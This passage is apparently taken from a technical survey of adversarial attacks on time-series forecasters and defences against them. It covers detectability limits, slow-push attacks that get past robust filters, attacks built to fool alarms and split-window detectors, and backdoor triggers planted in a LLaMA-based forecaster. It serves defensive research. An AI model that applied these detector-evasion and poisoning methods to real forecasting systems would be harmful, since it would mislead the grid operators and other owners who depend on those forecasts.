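Robust statistics already covers some adversaries. Strong contamination includes deliberate poisoning of a minority of the training data, and Wasserstein contamination includes small chosen changes to all of it. H-infinity filtering also covers chosen changes at test time, but it comes from control theory and mainly concerns linear models.

A narrower claim does hold. Suppose an attacker corrupts both the training history and the window. Let $\theta$ be the parameters that the clean history would have given, $\tilde\theta$ the parameters from the corrupted history, $x$ the true window and $\delta$ the change to it. The total movement of the forecast is

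$$f_{\tilde\theta}(x+\delta)-f_\theta(x) = \underbrace{f_{\tilde\theta}(x)-f_\theta(x)}_{\text{training-time corruption}} + \underbrace{f_{\tilde\theta}(x+\delta)-f_{\tilde\theta}(x)}_{\text{test-time attack}} .$$

Robust estimation can limit the first part by keeping $\tilde\theta$ close to $\theta$, but not the second, which depends on how sensitive the fitted function is to changes in its input window.

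For a linear forecaster, the second part follows exactly from the weights. Classical arguments also limit it when the forecast is itself a robust estimate of the window's centre, such as a median or a trimmed mean. A neural forecaster does not have fixed weights, and raising a reading may lower its forecast. Any limit on the damage from a test-time attack therefore has to come from analysing the trained network itself, which the classical theory of robust estimation does not do.

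## Can an adversarial perturbation be told from noise or an outlier by examining the series?

Outlier tests flag readings that are far from their predicted values, so they catch wild readings but can miss an attack that keeps every reading close to its prediction. Jiao, Tang and colleagues, in *Ensuring Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting with A Robust Statistical Method*, note that extreme outliers in load data are easy to identify, while more carefully designed attacks can escape detection. If a forecaster's owner can spot altered readings, they can discard them before making a forecast, and the forecaster's sensitivity matters much less. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (2019) shows how false inputs can push forecasts of electricity demand up or down, and recommends anomaly detection and robust statistics as countermeasures.

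### How small a change can anyone detect?

Suppose the clean readings have independent normal errors around a known mean, with a standard deviation of 1. An attacker changes each of the 128 readings in a window by 0.1, some up and some down. Because an outlier test checks all 128 readings, it can limit false alarms to 5% of clean windows only by ignoring deviations of up to 3.54 standard deviations. With that threshold, it flags the attacked window only about 5.3% of the time, compared with 5% for a clean one.

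A better test combines the evidence from all the readings. Imagine an observer who knows the exact pattern of changes $\delta_i$ and only has to decide whether it is present. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on choosing between two known distributions, the best test compares this weighted sum with a threshold:

$$T = \frac{\sum_i \delta_i\,(y_i-\mu)}{\sigma\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2}} .$$

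$T$ has a standard deviation of 1 with or without an attack. Its mean is 0 for a clean window and $d$ for an attacked one, where

$$d = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2}}{\sigma} = 0.1\times\sqrt{128} \approx 1.13 .$$

A threshold of 1.645 gives false alarms on 5% of clean windows. At this threshold, even an observer who knows the attack's pattern detects it with probability only $1-\Phi(1.645-1.13)$, or about 30%. An observer who does not know the pattern and only checks whether the readings vary more than usual detects it about 6% of the time.

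The chance of detection depends on how much the attacker changes and on how predictable the series is. In the next table, the change is always 0.1 per reading and the false-alarm rate is 5%. The last two rows use a smoother series, a first-order autoregression with $\phi=0.9$ and the same overall standard deviation of 1.

| Attack | $d$ | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 128 readings of white noise | 1.13 | 30% |
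| 512 readings, or four separate windows of 128 | 2.26 | 73% |
| 1,152 readings, or nine separate windows of 128 | 3.39 | 96% |
| 128 readings of the smoother series, up and down in turn | 4.91 | over 99.9% |
| 128 readings of the smoother series, all up | 0.28 | 9% |

A longer record helps identify a perturbation only if the attacker also changed the additional readings. Repeated attacks add evidence only if they change different readings, because overlapping windows can contain the same false values.

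In the smoother series, the unpredictable part of each reading has a standard deviation of only 0.44. Changes that alternate in sign shift each one-step forecast error by 0.19, while raising every reading by 0.1 shifts each error after the first by only 0.01. In a smooth series, jagged perturbations are therefore much easier to detect than smooth ones, such as the uniform rise that harms exponential smoothing most when the size of each change is capped. If the observer has to estimate the mean from the same altered record, a constant change cannot be detected.

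For a linear forecaster and white noise, the same number $d$ limits the harm an attack can do. If the forecast has weights $w_i$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\Big|\sum_i w_i\delta_i\Big| \;\le\; d\times\sigma\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2} ,$$

where $\sigma\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$ is the standard deviation that ordinary noise gives the forecast. An attack that our observer would catch only 30% of the time can therefore move the forecast by at most 1.13 of these standard deviations. To move it by three, the attacker has to accept at least a 91% chance of detection. But the comparison is with an observer who knows the pattern and the clean mean, and a real monitor knows neither. The owner can calculate the most harmful pattern from the forecaster's weights, but the attacker may choose a different one.

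A monitor that runs all year also needs a false-alarm rate much lower than 5%, because one check a day at that rate would give about 18 false alarms a year. Allowing only one a year lowers the chance of detecting the original 128-reading attack from 30% to 5%.

### A slow push through a robust filter

A robust filter limits the effect of each surprising reading but not the total effect of many unsurprising ones. For example, with a smoothing parameter of 0.3, a reading 20 above the forecast would raise the level of ordinary exponential smoothing by 6. The robust exponential smoothing of Gelper and colleagues, with the same smoothing parameter, a cutoff of 2 and a scale fixed at 1 for simplicity, treats that reading as 2 above the forecast, so the level rises by only 0.6.

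Now suppose the true readings stay at 100 and an attacker reports a value exactly 2 above the current forecast each time.

| Step | Forecast | False reading | New level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 102.0 | 100.6 |
| 2 | 100.6 | 102.6 | 101.2 |
| 3 | 101.2 | 103.2 | 101.8 |
| 10 | 105.4 | 107.4 | 106.0 |

The filter never clips a reading, yet after ten steps the level has risen by 6, as much as the outlier would have raised it without the filter. In the full method the scale is not fixed, and each reading at the edge of the band widens the band by 14%. An attacker who follows the widening edge can raise the level by more than 13 in ten steps.

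These perturbations are large, with the tenth reading 7.4 above the truth and an average squared change of about 25. An attacker who could change each reading by at most 2 could never raise the level by more than 2. The example shows that a reading can be far from the truth but close to the forecast, because the forecast has moved too.

A test that adds up successive forecast errors would detect the push. Ten errors of 2 add up to 20, while the sum of ten independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 has a standard deviation of only 3.2. But a real rise in demand could produce the same readings, and a filter that did not follow the false rise would not follow the real one either. Later readings normally help to show whether a jump was a mistake or a lasting change, but here the attacker supplies those too. Gelper and colleagues mention a method by Kirkendall that classifies each reading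 as regular, an outlier or the start of a level shift, but an attacker can imitate any of the three.

### Attacks designed to pass a test

Anand, Nguyen and Pappas (2026), in *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models*, work out the best attack of this kind against a common alarm. An operator receives readings from $m$ sensors over a network and compares them with a model's predictions. The alarm combines the errors $z$ into one number and sounds when it exceeds a threshold:

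$$g = z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z > \tau ,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the errors' usual covariance. With one sensor, $g$ is the squared error divided by its usual variance. The attacker knows the model and wants to push the operator's estimate of the system as far as possible in a chosen direction, without raising the alarm rate from its normal value $p$ to more than $p+\Delta p$.

In the best attack on a linear system, each false reading has two parts. The first matches what the deceived model now expects, so it causes no error. The second is a small push whose size, in standard deviations of the error, is $\sqrt{\lambda}$. The limit on alarms determines $\lambda$:

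$$1-F_{\chi^2(m,\lambda)}(\tau) = p+\Delta p ,$$

where $F$ is the distribution function of $g$ when the errors contain the push. In exponential smoothing, this attack is a gentler version of the slow push through the filter, with the level moving a little further at each step.

In one of their tests, on a simulated mass and spring with three sensors, $p$ is 0.5% and $\lambda$ is 0.385. The push is about 0.62 standard deviations, which raises the alarm rate to only about 0.9%. Over the attack's 20 steps, that adds less than a tenth of an alarm on average. However, an observer who knew when the attack started and the direction of each push could combine all 20 steps. The earlier formula then gives $d=\sqrt{20\times0.385}\approx2.8$, so the observer would detect the attack 87% of the time at a 5% false-alarm rate.

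Anand and colleagues add a second alarm that uses the foundation model TimesFM instead of a model of the physical system:

1. TimesFM predicts each sensor's next reading from a window of past readings, 50 in the mass-and-spring test.
2. A stretch of clean data shows how large its errors usually are and how they vary together.
3. The alarm then applies the same kind of threshold to each new set of errors.
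4. A reading that sets off the alarm does not enter the window for later predictions.

They tested both alarms on replay attacks, in which the attacker records genuine readings and plays them back in a loop while the real system changes. Because the replayed readings are real measurements, checking whether each value is plausible would not detect the attack. On the mass and spring, the TimesFM alarm sounded consistently from about 20 steps after the replay began, around the time the recording started to repeat. The model-based alarm sounded for only three steps. On clean data, the false-alarm rates were 0.5% for TimesFM and 2.8% for the model-based alarm.

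TimesFM also detected the attacks designed to evade the model-based alarm. On a simulated power grid with 34 measurements, it detected them in all ten trials, while the model-based alarm never went off. TimesFM's false-alarm rate was somewhat high in the grid's replay test, which Anand and colleagues attribute to the short stretch of clean data.

The attacker in these tests did not know about the second alarm. Anand and colleagues also ran a small test, which they call preliminary, with an attacker who could query the second alarm and tried to avoid both. It used one sensor and ten trials. The attack moved the operator's estimate by an average of 0.007, compared with 0.637 for an attacker who ignored the second alarm. This is encouraging, but the attacker refined the attack with only 20 rounds of random search, and a better search might have done more harm. An attacker could instead use TimesFM's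 public parameters to follow its gradient, a method that did great damage in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

*When Foundation Models Are One-Liners* examines five families of foundation models, including TimesFM, and questions how much they add as general anomaly detectors. *Complexity- and Statistics-Guided Anomaly Detection in Time Series Foundation Models* finds that such models can reconstruct normal and abnormal data about equally well, which hides the anomalies. This often happens in data dominated by slow movements, which a patient attacker would also choose.

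### Checking whether forecasts agree

A detector can also test how the forecaster responds to the window. Large pretrained forecasters accept windows of different lengths, so Ma, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check*, split a window into interleaved parts, such as the odd-numbered and even-numbered readings, and make a forecast from each. On clean data, the forecasts should be similar. A perturbation designed for the full window need not affect each part in the same way, so the forecasts may disagree. The detector raises an alarm when the correlation between them falls below a threshold set using clean data alone.

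They tested the method on transformer temperatures, energy use in northern Illinois, and electricity consumption in Romania. They used the query-based attack that Liu and colleagues designed for language-model forecasters. The ranges cover the three datasets and, for TimeGPT, three ways of splitting each window.

| Forecaster | False alarms | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| TimeGPT | 0–5.2% | 0–7.3% |
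| TimeLLM | 1.0–7.2% | 0.9–8.7% |
| TimesFM | 0–3.9% | 0–1.9% |

Some of the test sets are small. The TimeGPT test on the transformer data had only 66 clean windows, so each false alarm adds 1.5 percentage points to the false-alarm rate. In tests of three gradient attacks on TimesFM, the detector also missed no more than 1% of cases, with a false-alarm rate of 3.9%. The strongest attack raised the average absolute error from 0.257 to 0.665. About 30% of the attacks that the detector missed did not increase the forecast error.

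A stricter threshold reduces missed attacks but increases false alarms. In another test with TimesFM on the transformer data, it lowered missed attacks from 8.7% to 2.9% and raised false alarms from 1.9% to 5.8%.

Ma and colleagues argue that an attacker who knows about the detector cannot predict how the defender will split the window. The detector still worked when they tested several splits and an attack that changed only 40% of the readings. But none of these attackers chose a perturbation to make the separate forecasts agree. If a forecaster follows changes of level, an attacker could do this by adding 2 to every reading. The forecast from each part would rise by only 2, but the correlation between the forecasts would not change, so the detector would miss the attack however the window was split.

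Detectors that work on one kind of attack can also do badly on another. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues tested a detector that looks for unusual patterns in a network's internal representation of its input. On their selective attacks, its F1 score never exceeded 0.27, where a perfect detector would score 1.

Another option is to compare related series. If two neighbouring regions have similar weather, their electricity demand should move together, and a false input in one region might disturb that relationship. In *Exploring Physical-Based Constraints in Short-Term Load Forecasting*, Dezvarei, Tomsovic and colleagues (2022) falsified the temperature data for one of two neighbouring zones of the Texas grid and calculated five measures of the distance between the two zones' forecasts.

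The measures changed inconsistently. One that converts each series into a string of symbols rose from 1.74 to 2.45 with one forecasting model and fell from 1.42 to 1.00 with another. Dezvarei and colleagues conclude that such fixed measures are not reliable across scenarios. Their "attack" was random Gaussian noise, so the experiment does not show how the method would perform against an attacker who knew about it and kept the two zones consistent. Checking each series on its own is also not enough, because indirect attacks like those in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* leave the target's record unchanged.

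### Manipulated electricity data

Much of the work on detecting manipulated forecasting data concerns electricity demand. *A Self-scaled Approximate $\ell_0$ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) cites the 2015 attacks on three Ukrainian power companies and a 2018 cyberattack on a major US provider of load forecasts as reasons for the interest. In one of its simulated attacks on historical data, the attacker raises the recorded load in a percentage of the hours, which are picked at random. A model fitted to such data tends to forecast too much demand, which wastes money. Lowering the loads instead leads to forecasts that are too low and a greater risk of brownouts.

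A detector can find values raised at randomly chosen hours fairly easily, because each one sits among normal values. Yue, Hong and Wang (2019), in *Descriptive Analytics-Based Anomaly Detection for Cybersecure Load Forecasting*, address long runs of false readings. They warn that a coordinated attack can make existing outlier detection ineffective, and propose two detectors. The second finds more attacks and raises fewer false alarms than the first. *Machine Learning-Based Anomaly Detection for Load Forecasting Under Cyberattacks* reports relatively high accuracy on public load data and tests its detector on thousands of randomly simulated attacks. Random attacks, however many, do not show how well the detector would work against an attacker who studies it and looks for a case it misses.

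The survey *Forecasting* describes a method, published in 2019, of poisoning load data that could fool existing forecasting systems even when they included anomaly detection. The survey identifies new kinds of attack that fool detectors as a major concern.

### Real events that look like attacks

A detector can also mistake a real event for an attack. In April 2021, the government of Delhi imposed a weekend curfew because of COVID-19 and then a full lockdown, and electricity demand fell as businesses closed. *Cyber Risk Identification and Classification-Based Load Forecasting Tool for Pandemic Situations* (Shivran, Swire-Thompson and colleagues, 2025) points out that such changes can resemble an attack and that an attacker can hide an attack among them. Earlier studies it cites found that the pandemic changed demand by 13–30%.

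Their tool uses information from outside the series. It forecasts each day's demand from recent days and then adjusts for the severity of government restrictions. A full lockdown reduces the forecast by a set fraction, and the reduction shrinks exponentially as restrictions ease. If a full lockdown cuts demand by 30% and the exponential base is 2, restrictions one unit less severe cut it by 15%. A drop that matches the government's orders no longer looks suspicious, but an attacker could time a false drop to coincide with those orders.

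The tool also sorts suspicious data into six types of attack, including pulses, ramps and random increases. These types describe the shape of a change, and real events can produce the same shapes, such as a ramp when a factory gradually starts up new machines.

A detector that mistakes a real change for an attack can keep repeating the mistake. In the published algorithm for the TimesFM alarm, readings that set off the alarm never enter the window. After a large, lasting change in level, TimesFM would keep predicting from the old readings, and the alarm would keep sounding until someone reset it. The robust filter would move towards the new level, though slowly.

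When attacks are rare, most alarms are false even if the detector is good. For TimesFM on the Illinois data, Ma and colleagues' detector missed 1% of attacks and raised false alarms on 3.9% of clean windows. If one window in 1,000 contained an attack, this detector would raise about 39 false alarms and one correct alarm per 1,000 windows, so the chance that a given alarm was correct would be 2.5%.

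Bayes' rule shows what the series $y$ can contribute to a judgment about intention:

$$\frac{P(\text{attack}\mid y)}{P(\text{accident}\mid y)} = \frac{P(y\mid\text{attack})}{P(y\mid\text{accident})}\times\frac{P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{accident})} .$$

If an attacker produces the same kinds of records as accidents do, and equally often, the first ratio on the right is 1 and the series doesn't help distinguish an attack from an accident. Someone who wanted a higher forecast for the workshop could have written the clerk's mistaken 161 on purpose, and the two records would be identical.

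A perturbation can be evidence of intent if it matches the pattern most harmful to a particular forecaster. A faulty meter is very unlikely to raise and lower 128 readings in exactly the order given by a neural network's gradient. To check for a match, the owner needs a good estimate of the clean readings, and the changes must be large enough to stand out from the noise. A match is much weaker evidence for exponential smoothing, because a badly calibrated meter can produce the most harmful pattern by accident.

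## What must a defence do against outliers, and what must it do against an adversary?

Since some harmful perturbations look exactly like ordinary data, a forecaster has to stay usable even when nobody detects them. A defence against outliers must limit the effect of any one reading, however wild. Write $x^{(i\to v)}$ for the window $x$ with reading $i$ replaced by the value $v$. The defence needs a finite limit $B$ such that

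$$|f(x^{(i\to v)})-f(x)| \le B \quad\text{for every reading } i \text{ and every value } v .$$

A defence against an adversary with budget $\eta$ must limit how far the forecast moves over every change within that budget:

$$|f(x+\delta)-f(x)| \le \varepsilon \quad\text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|\le\eta .$$

A forecaster can meet either requirement without meeting the other. In exponential smoothing, changing every reading by at most 0.1 moves the forecast by at most 0.1, but a single outlier can move it by any amount. A rule that forecasts 90 if the latest reading is below 100 and 110 otherwise has the opposite weakness. No outlier can move its forecast by more than 20, but changing the latest reading from 99.95 to 100.05 moves it by the full 20.

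| | Against outliers | Against an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| What the defence bounds | The effect of any one reading, or of a small share of them | The movement of the forecast |
| Over which changes | Changes of any size to a minority of readings | Every change within the budget, including small changes to all readings |
| Guarantee | A bounded influence function and a breakdown point | A certificate (a proved limit on the movement), or none in the case of adversarial training |
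| Cost on clean data | About 6% more squared error for robust Holt–Winters in simulations | For the network DeepAR, anything from a lower error to nearly double |
| Test | Wild readings at random times and at the end of the window | A search for the worst change by someone who knows the whole system |

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training chooses the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss on the training windows. Adversarial training minimises the average loss after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each window:

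$$\min_\theta \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N \max_{\delta_n\in\mathcal S}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_n+\delta_n),\,y_n\big).$$

The usual procedure alternates between the two problems:

1. Take a batch of training windows $x_n$ and the values $y_n$ that followed them.
2. Hold the parameters fixed and use PGD to search for the most harmful change to each window.
3. Hold those changes fixed and adjust the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered windows.
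4. Repeat with a new batch.

If the search takes ten steps, each update needs about eleven gradient calculations instead of one. Yoon and colleagues describe adversarial training as arguably the most successful defence in practice, but note that it has no theoretical guarantee. The search in step 2 may miss the worst change, in which case the trained network may resist the changes that search finds but not those a better search would find.

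In *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, Linbo Liu and colleagues propose a "mini-max defence" that replaces the search with a second model that generates perturbations. This generator alters a random subset of the series, drawing the changes from a normal distribution whose mean and variance it has learned. Training alternates between making the generator's changes more harmful and making the forecaster more accurate on the altered data.

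### Limits on sensitivity

For a linear forecaster, the inner maximum has an exact solution. If each reading may change by at most $e$, the attacker can move the forecast by up to $e\sum_i|w_i|$ and will move it away from the true value. The worst absolute error is therefore

$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le e}\Big|y-\sum_i w_i(x_i+\delta_i)\Big| = \Big|y-\sum_i w_ix_i\Big| + e\sum_i|w_i| .$$

Adversarial training with absolute error is therefore ordinary training plus a penalty on the absolute weights, as in the lasso. If the budget instead limits the root of the perturbation's summed squares to $\eta$, the penalty is $\eta\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$. The robust least-squares result given earlier has a similar form, but there the attacker has one budget for the whole training set. Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs or parts of a model during training, also has a worst-case interpretation, given by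 Blanchet and colleagues.

The penalty reduces accuracy on clean data. Suppose a series follows a first-order autoregression with $\phi=0.5$ and normal shocks of variance 1, and an attacker can change the latest reading by up to 0.3, about a quarter of the series' standard deviation. A model fitted to a long record gives that reading a weight of 0.20 with the penalty, instead of 0.5. The worst shift in the forecast falls from 0.15 to 0.06, while the mean squared error on clean data rises by 12%.

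A defence can limit how much each layer of a neural network stretches a change in its input. If no layer stretches a change by more than a factor of 2, ten layers stretch it by at most a factor of $2^{10}=1{,}024$. This bound is valid but may be far above the network's real sensitivity. Yoon and colleagues note that defences which control sensitivity directly have worked only for models of moderate size.

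### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can make a trained forecaster less sensitive without retraining it. Yoon and colleagues apply it to forecasters that output a probability distribution:

1. Add independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every reading in the window.
2. Draw one possible future from the forecaster's output for this noisy window.
3. Repeat with fresh noise, 100 times in their experiments.
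4. Use the collection of futures as the forecast.

Smoothing makes sharp changes in the forecaster's response more gradual. With $\sigma=2$, the average forecast from the 90-or-110 rule rises by at most about 4 units per unit of reading as the latest reading passes 100. A change of 0.1 in that reading can therefore move the average forecast by only about 0.4, compared with 20 without smoothing. Smoothing leaves a linear model's average forecast unchanged because the added noise cancels out.

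The certificate limits the Wasserstein distance $W_1$ between the smoothed forecasts before and after an attack. Let $G_x(r)$ be the probability that the smoothed forecast for one future date is at most $r$, and let $q$ and $\Phi$ be the standard normal density and distribution function. Yoon and colleagues prove that

$$\limsup_{\|\delta\|_2\to 0}\frac{W_1(G_x,G_{x+\delta})}{\|\delta\|_2} \;\le\; \frac1\sigma\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} q\big(\Phi^{-1}(G_x(r))\big)\,dr .$$

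If the smoothed forecast is normal with standard deviation $s$, the right-hand side is $s/\sigma$. For example, if $s$ is 3 kilowatt-hours and $\sigma$ is 2, a very small perturbation moves the forecast by at most about 1.5 times the perturbation's length. Increasing $\sigma$ lowers this limit unless $s$ grows at least in proportion.

This result covers only vanishingly small changes. A second result covers any budget $\eta$ and limits the movement to $C\eta$. It assumes that some function $b(r)$ with a finite integral caps the probability of a forecast of size $r$ or more, whatever the window. The proof gives

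$$C = \frac1\sigma\int_0^\infty b(r)\,dr\times\mathbb E\|Z\| ,$$

where $Z$ is a list of independent standard normal numbers, one for each reading. A forecaster with a bounded mean and variance satisfies the assumption, but one that follows the level of the series to any height does not.

Yoon and colleagues do not calculate $C$ for a trained model, and it can be too large to be useful. If a forecaster's output always lies between −10 and 10, the window has 96 readings and $\sigma$ is 0.5, then $C$ is about 195. For a perturbation of length 1, the certificate therefore bounds the change in output at about 195, although two outputs can never differ by more than 20. The certificate also treats each future date separately, and it bounds only how far the forecast moves, not its error, so a forecaster that always predicts the same number would satisfy it however inaccurate that number was.

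### What smoothing and noise did for DeepAR

Yoon and colleagues tested smoothing on DeepAR, a recurrent network that outputs a distribution. They also tested noise training, which adds random noise to the training data. Their attacker may change each reading $x_i$ by $\delta_i$, provided the squares of $\delta_i/x_i$ sum to at most $\eta^2$. With $\eta=1$, the attacker can change each of 96 readings by about 10% or double a single one. Both defences also used noise proportional to the readings.

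The table gives the total absolute error divided by the total of the true values, for the last date in the forecast period. The attacks have $\eta=1$, and the figures are averages over ten runs.

| Data | No defence | Smoothing | Noise training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates, clean | 0.036 | 0.043 | 0.022 | 0.023 |
| Exchange rates, attacked | 0.210 | 0.192 | 0.117 | 0.099 |
| M4 daily series, clean | 0.062 | 0.065 | 0.056 | 0.055 |
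| M4 daily series, attacked | 0.376 | 0.327 | 0.219 | 0.194 |
| Traffic, clean | 0.183 | 0.229 | 0.179 | 0.213 |
| Traffic, attacked | 0.435 | 0.389 | 0.378 | 0.348 |
| Electricity, clean | 0.093 | 0.093 | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| Electricity, attacked | 0.403 | 0.401 | 0.306 | 0.307 |

Noise training helped more than smoothing on every dataset, even though only smoothing has a certificate. It helped most against moderate attacks. With $\eta=0.4$, it reduced the exchange-rate error from 0.111 to 0.025. With $\eta=1.4$, however, the noise-trained model had an error of 0.493 on the M4 series, compared with 0.442 for the undefended model. Even with both defences, an attack with $\eta=1$ raised the error to between 1.6 and 4.3 times its clean value.

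Noise training also improved accuracy on clean data, which Yoon and colleagues had not expected, when measured over the whole forecast period on the three datasets for which they report it. But for the first date of the exchange-rate forecasts, the clean error rose from 0.008 to 0.013 with noise training and to 0.015 with smoothing.

### Defences against attacks through related series

In *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, the attacker leaves the target series alone and alters the history of other series in a group of ten. Each altered reading can change by up to half the largest value in the window. The forecaster is DeepVAR, a multivariate version of DeepAR. The table gives the average quantile loss with no attack and under the largest attack, which can alter up to nine series. This loss measures the accuracy of the whole predicted distribution. The smoothed model was also trained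 on noisy data.

| Data | No defence | Noise training | Smoothing | Mini-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, clean | 0.228 | 0.157 | 0.153 | 0.184 |
| Traffic, attacked | 0.464 | 0.406 | 0.424 | 0.197 |
| Electricity, clean | 0.285 | 0.229 | 0.218 | 0.215 |
| Electricity, attacked | 0.828 | 0.841 | 0.833 | 0.750 |
| Taxi rides, clean | 1.214 | 1.214 | 1.257 | 1.045 |
| Taxi rides, attacked | 2.561 | 2.553 | 2.542 | 2.237 |
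| Wikipedia views, clean | 0.165 | 0.087 | 0.080 | 0.233 |
| Wikipedia views, attacked | 0.628 | 0.436 | 0.445 | 0.219 |

The mini-max defence did best against the largest attack on all four datasets, but its lead on the electricity dataset was small and depended on how error was measured. Under the same attack, average percentage error on that dataset was 101% without a defence and 125% with the mini-max defence, although both figures varied widely between tests. When the attacker instead used a perturbation generator and altered one series on average, all three defences did worse on electricity than no defence.

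Some of the apparent robustness may come from attacks that happened to make the forecast more accurate. On the Wikipedia data, attacking three series reduced the mini-max model's loss from 0.233 to 0.147. The attacker was trying to halve or double the model's forecast, which can bring an inaccurate forecast closer to the true value.

Linbo Liu and colleagues also prove a certificate for smoothing with $d$ series. For any perturbation $\delta$, it limits the change in the probability that the forecasts all stay below any given set of values:

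$$\sup_r|G(r)-G_\delta(r)| \le \frac{\sqrt d}{\sigma}\,\|\delta\|_2 .$$

Probabilities never differ by more than 1, so with ten series and $\sigma=0.1$ the certificate is informative only when $\|\delta\|_2$ is below 0.032. The experiments measure perturbations as proportions of the readings, so changing one reading by 3.2% reaches that threshold. A standard fact about normal distributions gives a tighter bound on the difference, $2\Phi(\|\delta\|_2/2\sigma)-1$, but changing one reading by 50% raises this bound to 0.99. The experiments therefore tested attacks far larger than those for which the certificate gives a useful guarantee.

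### Does one protection carry over to the other?

Yoon and colleagues also tested how models trained with noise respond to a single extreme reading. They added one new reading, multiplied by 2 or 10, to the window and measured the relative change in the forecasts for the remaining dates.

| Data | Doubled, no defence | Doubled, noise training | Tenfold, no defence | Tenfold, noise training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
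| Exchange rates | 0.150 | 0.036 | 0.391 | 0.190 |
| M4 daily series | 0.269 | 0.097 | 0.723 | 0.619 |
| Traffic | 0.096 | 0.065 | 0.170 | 0.140 |
| Electricity | 0.088 | 0.037 | 0.435 | 0.291 |

The same training reduced the damage from both attacks and outliers, but it did not bound the influence of the wild reading. The forecasts kept moving further as the reading grew, whereas robust exponential smoothing gives the same forecast for a reading of 161 as for one of 1,610. The training also helped least on the M4 series, where the wild reading did the most damage.

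Data augmentation can also protect time-series classifiers. Han (2025), in *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification*, developed five defences that alter the training data. An ensemble of the techniques protected better than adversarial training with PGD, and each of the five needed at most 14% more computation than the original model.

Few published experiments attack a forecaster protected by a median filter, clipping or a robust loss, and few test adversarially trained forecasters on very large outliers, but part of the answer follows from the mathematics. A robust loss limits how much bad targets can distort the parameters, but it does not limit how sensitive the fitted model is to its input window. Adversarial training of a linear model shrinks the weights but does not bound the effect of an outlier. In the autoregression above, it reduces the effect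 of an error of 60 in the latest reading from 30 to 12, but an error of 600 still moves the forecast by 120.

Clipping never enlarges a small change if the clipping band stays fixed, so it protects against outliers without helping an attacker. Discarding suspicious readings can help an attacker. Suppose the workshop's forecast is 100, the scale is 2, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and a rule discards any reading more than three scale units from the forecast. A true reading of 105.9 raises the level to 102.95. If an attacker raises the reading by 0.2, the rule discards it and the level stays at 100. Clipping at two scale units replaces both readings with 104, so the attacker's change doesn't affect the level. The function that Muler and colleagues used in their ARMA method has a milder form of the weakness that discarding has, because it falls from 2 to 0 as the residual rises from 2 to 3.

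### Defences for foundation models

Accuracy on clean data does not protect a pretrained model from either kind of corruption. *TS-Fault* (2026) compares 21 forecasting models on structural faults, which disrupt patterns such as periodicity or the way related series move together. TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai were among the most accurate on clean data, but the faults increased their errors by the largest factors of any models tested. The suggested cause is that these models rely on patterns learned in pretraining and cannot adapt when a fault breaks them.

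Zhang and colleagues suggest that sparse architectures and pretraining on several tasks may help against attacks, although TimeMoE, their sparse model, resisted only PGD.

Achar (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness in Time-Series Foundation Models via Causal Tracing*, repairs the weights of TimesFM 2.5 directly:

1. Divide the window of 1,024 readings into four equal segments and attack the one with the steepest gradients.
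2. Trace the effect of the attack through the network to find the layer responsible for the bad forecast.
3. Change one weight matrix in that layer so that the attacked window produces the clean forecast.

The edit has the form $W' = W + ab^\top$, where $a$ and $b$ are vectors. It adds $a(b^\top k)$ to the layer's response to an internal signal $k$, so signals with $b^\top k = 0$ are unaffected. On four electricity series, the edit reduced the squared error under PGD by factors of 96 to 860 and barely changed other forecasts. It also repaired forecasts under two other gradient attacks at a range of perturbation budgets.

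These results show that a small edit can undo known attacks, and that several attacks work through the same part of the network. The edit's narrowness limits its side effects but may also leave room for a new attack, because a perturbation whose internal signal overlaps little with $b$ would avoid the repair. An attacker with the edited weights could search for such a perturbation.

*TimeGuard* (2026) addresses backdoors, in which an attacker plants a pattern in the training data so that the trained model produces a forecast of the attacker's choice whenever the pattern appears in its input window. One test used road-traffic sensor data and a forecaster built on the language model LLaMA-7B. Without a defence, the model's average error was 21.0 on clean data, and when the pattern was present its forecasts differed from the attacker's target by an average of 6.0. *TimeGuard* reports that its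 defence remains effective for this model. Training the model without a defence took 13.6 hours, so adversarial training with ten search steps would take about six days.

Another approach cleans the input window before the model uses it, as a robust filter does. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues cite work on power-system events that removes perturbations with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise. They note that defences often reduce accuracy and require more computation in exchange for robustness, which matters when a forecaster has to respond in real time.

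### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

A defence can defeat every attack designed without considering it and still fail against an attacker who takes it into account. For example, the twice-differenced model extends the line through the last two readings by ten steps. A median filter in front of the model replaces each reading with the median of that reading and the two before it. In this example, the true readings are all 100, and an attacker may change each by at most 2.

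| Last four readings | Forecast without the filter | Forecast with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100, 100 (true) | 100 | 100 |
| 100, 100, 100, 160 (outlier) | 760 | 100 |
| 100, 100, 98, 102 (attack on the model alone) | 142 | 100 |
| 98, 98, 102, 102 (attack on the model and filter) | 102 | 142 |

The filter completely removes the outlier and the first attack, but the second attack does as much damage as the first did without the filter. To do this, the attacker needs to know the filter but doesn't need a larger budget. A test with only the outlier and the first attack would wrongly suggest that the forecaster was safe.

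In a fair test, the attacker targets the whole system, including any filter, smoothing step or alarm. If the defence adds random noise, the attacker should average over many draws of that noise. Yoon and colleagues drew 100 sample paths from their smoothed models when attacking them. If the defence makes gradients unreliable, the test should include attacks that only query the system. If the defence edits the model's weights, as Achar's does, the tester should compute new perturbations from the edited weights.

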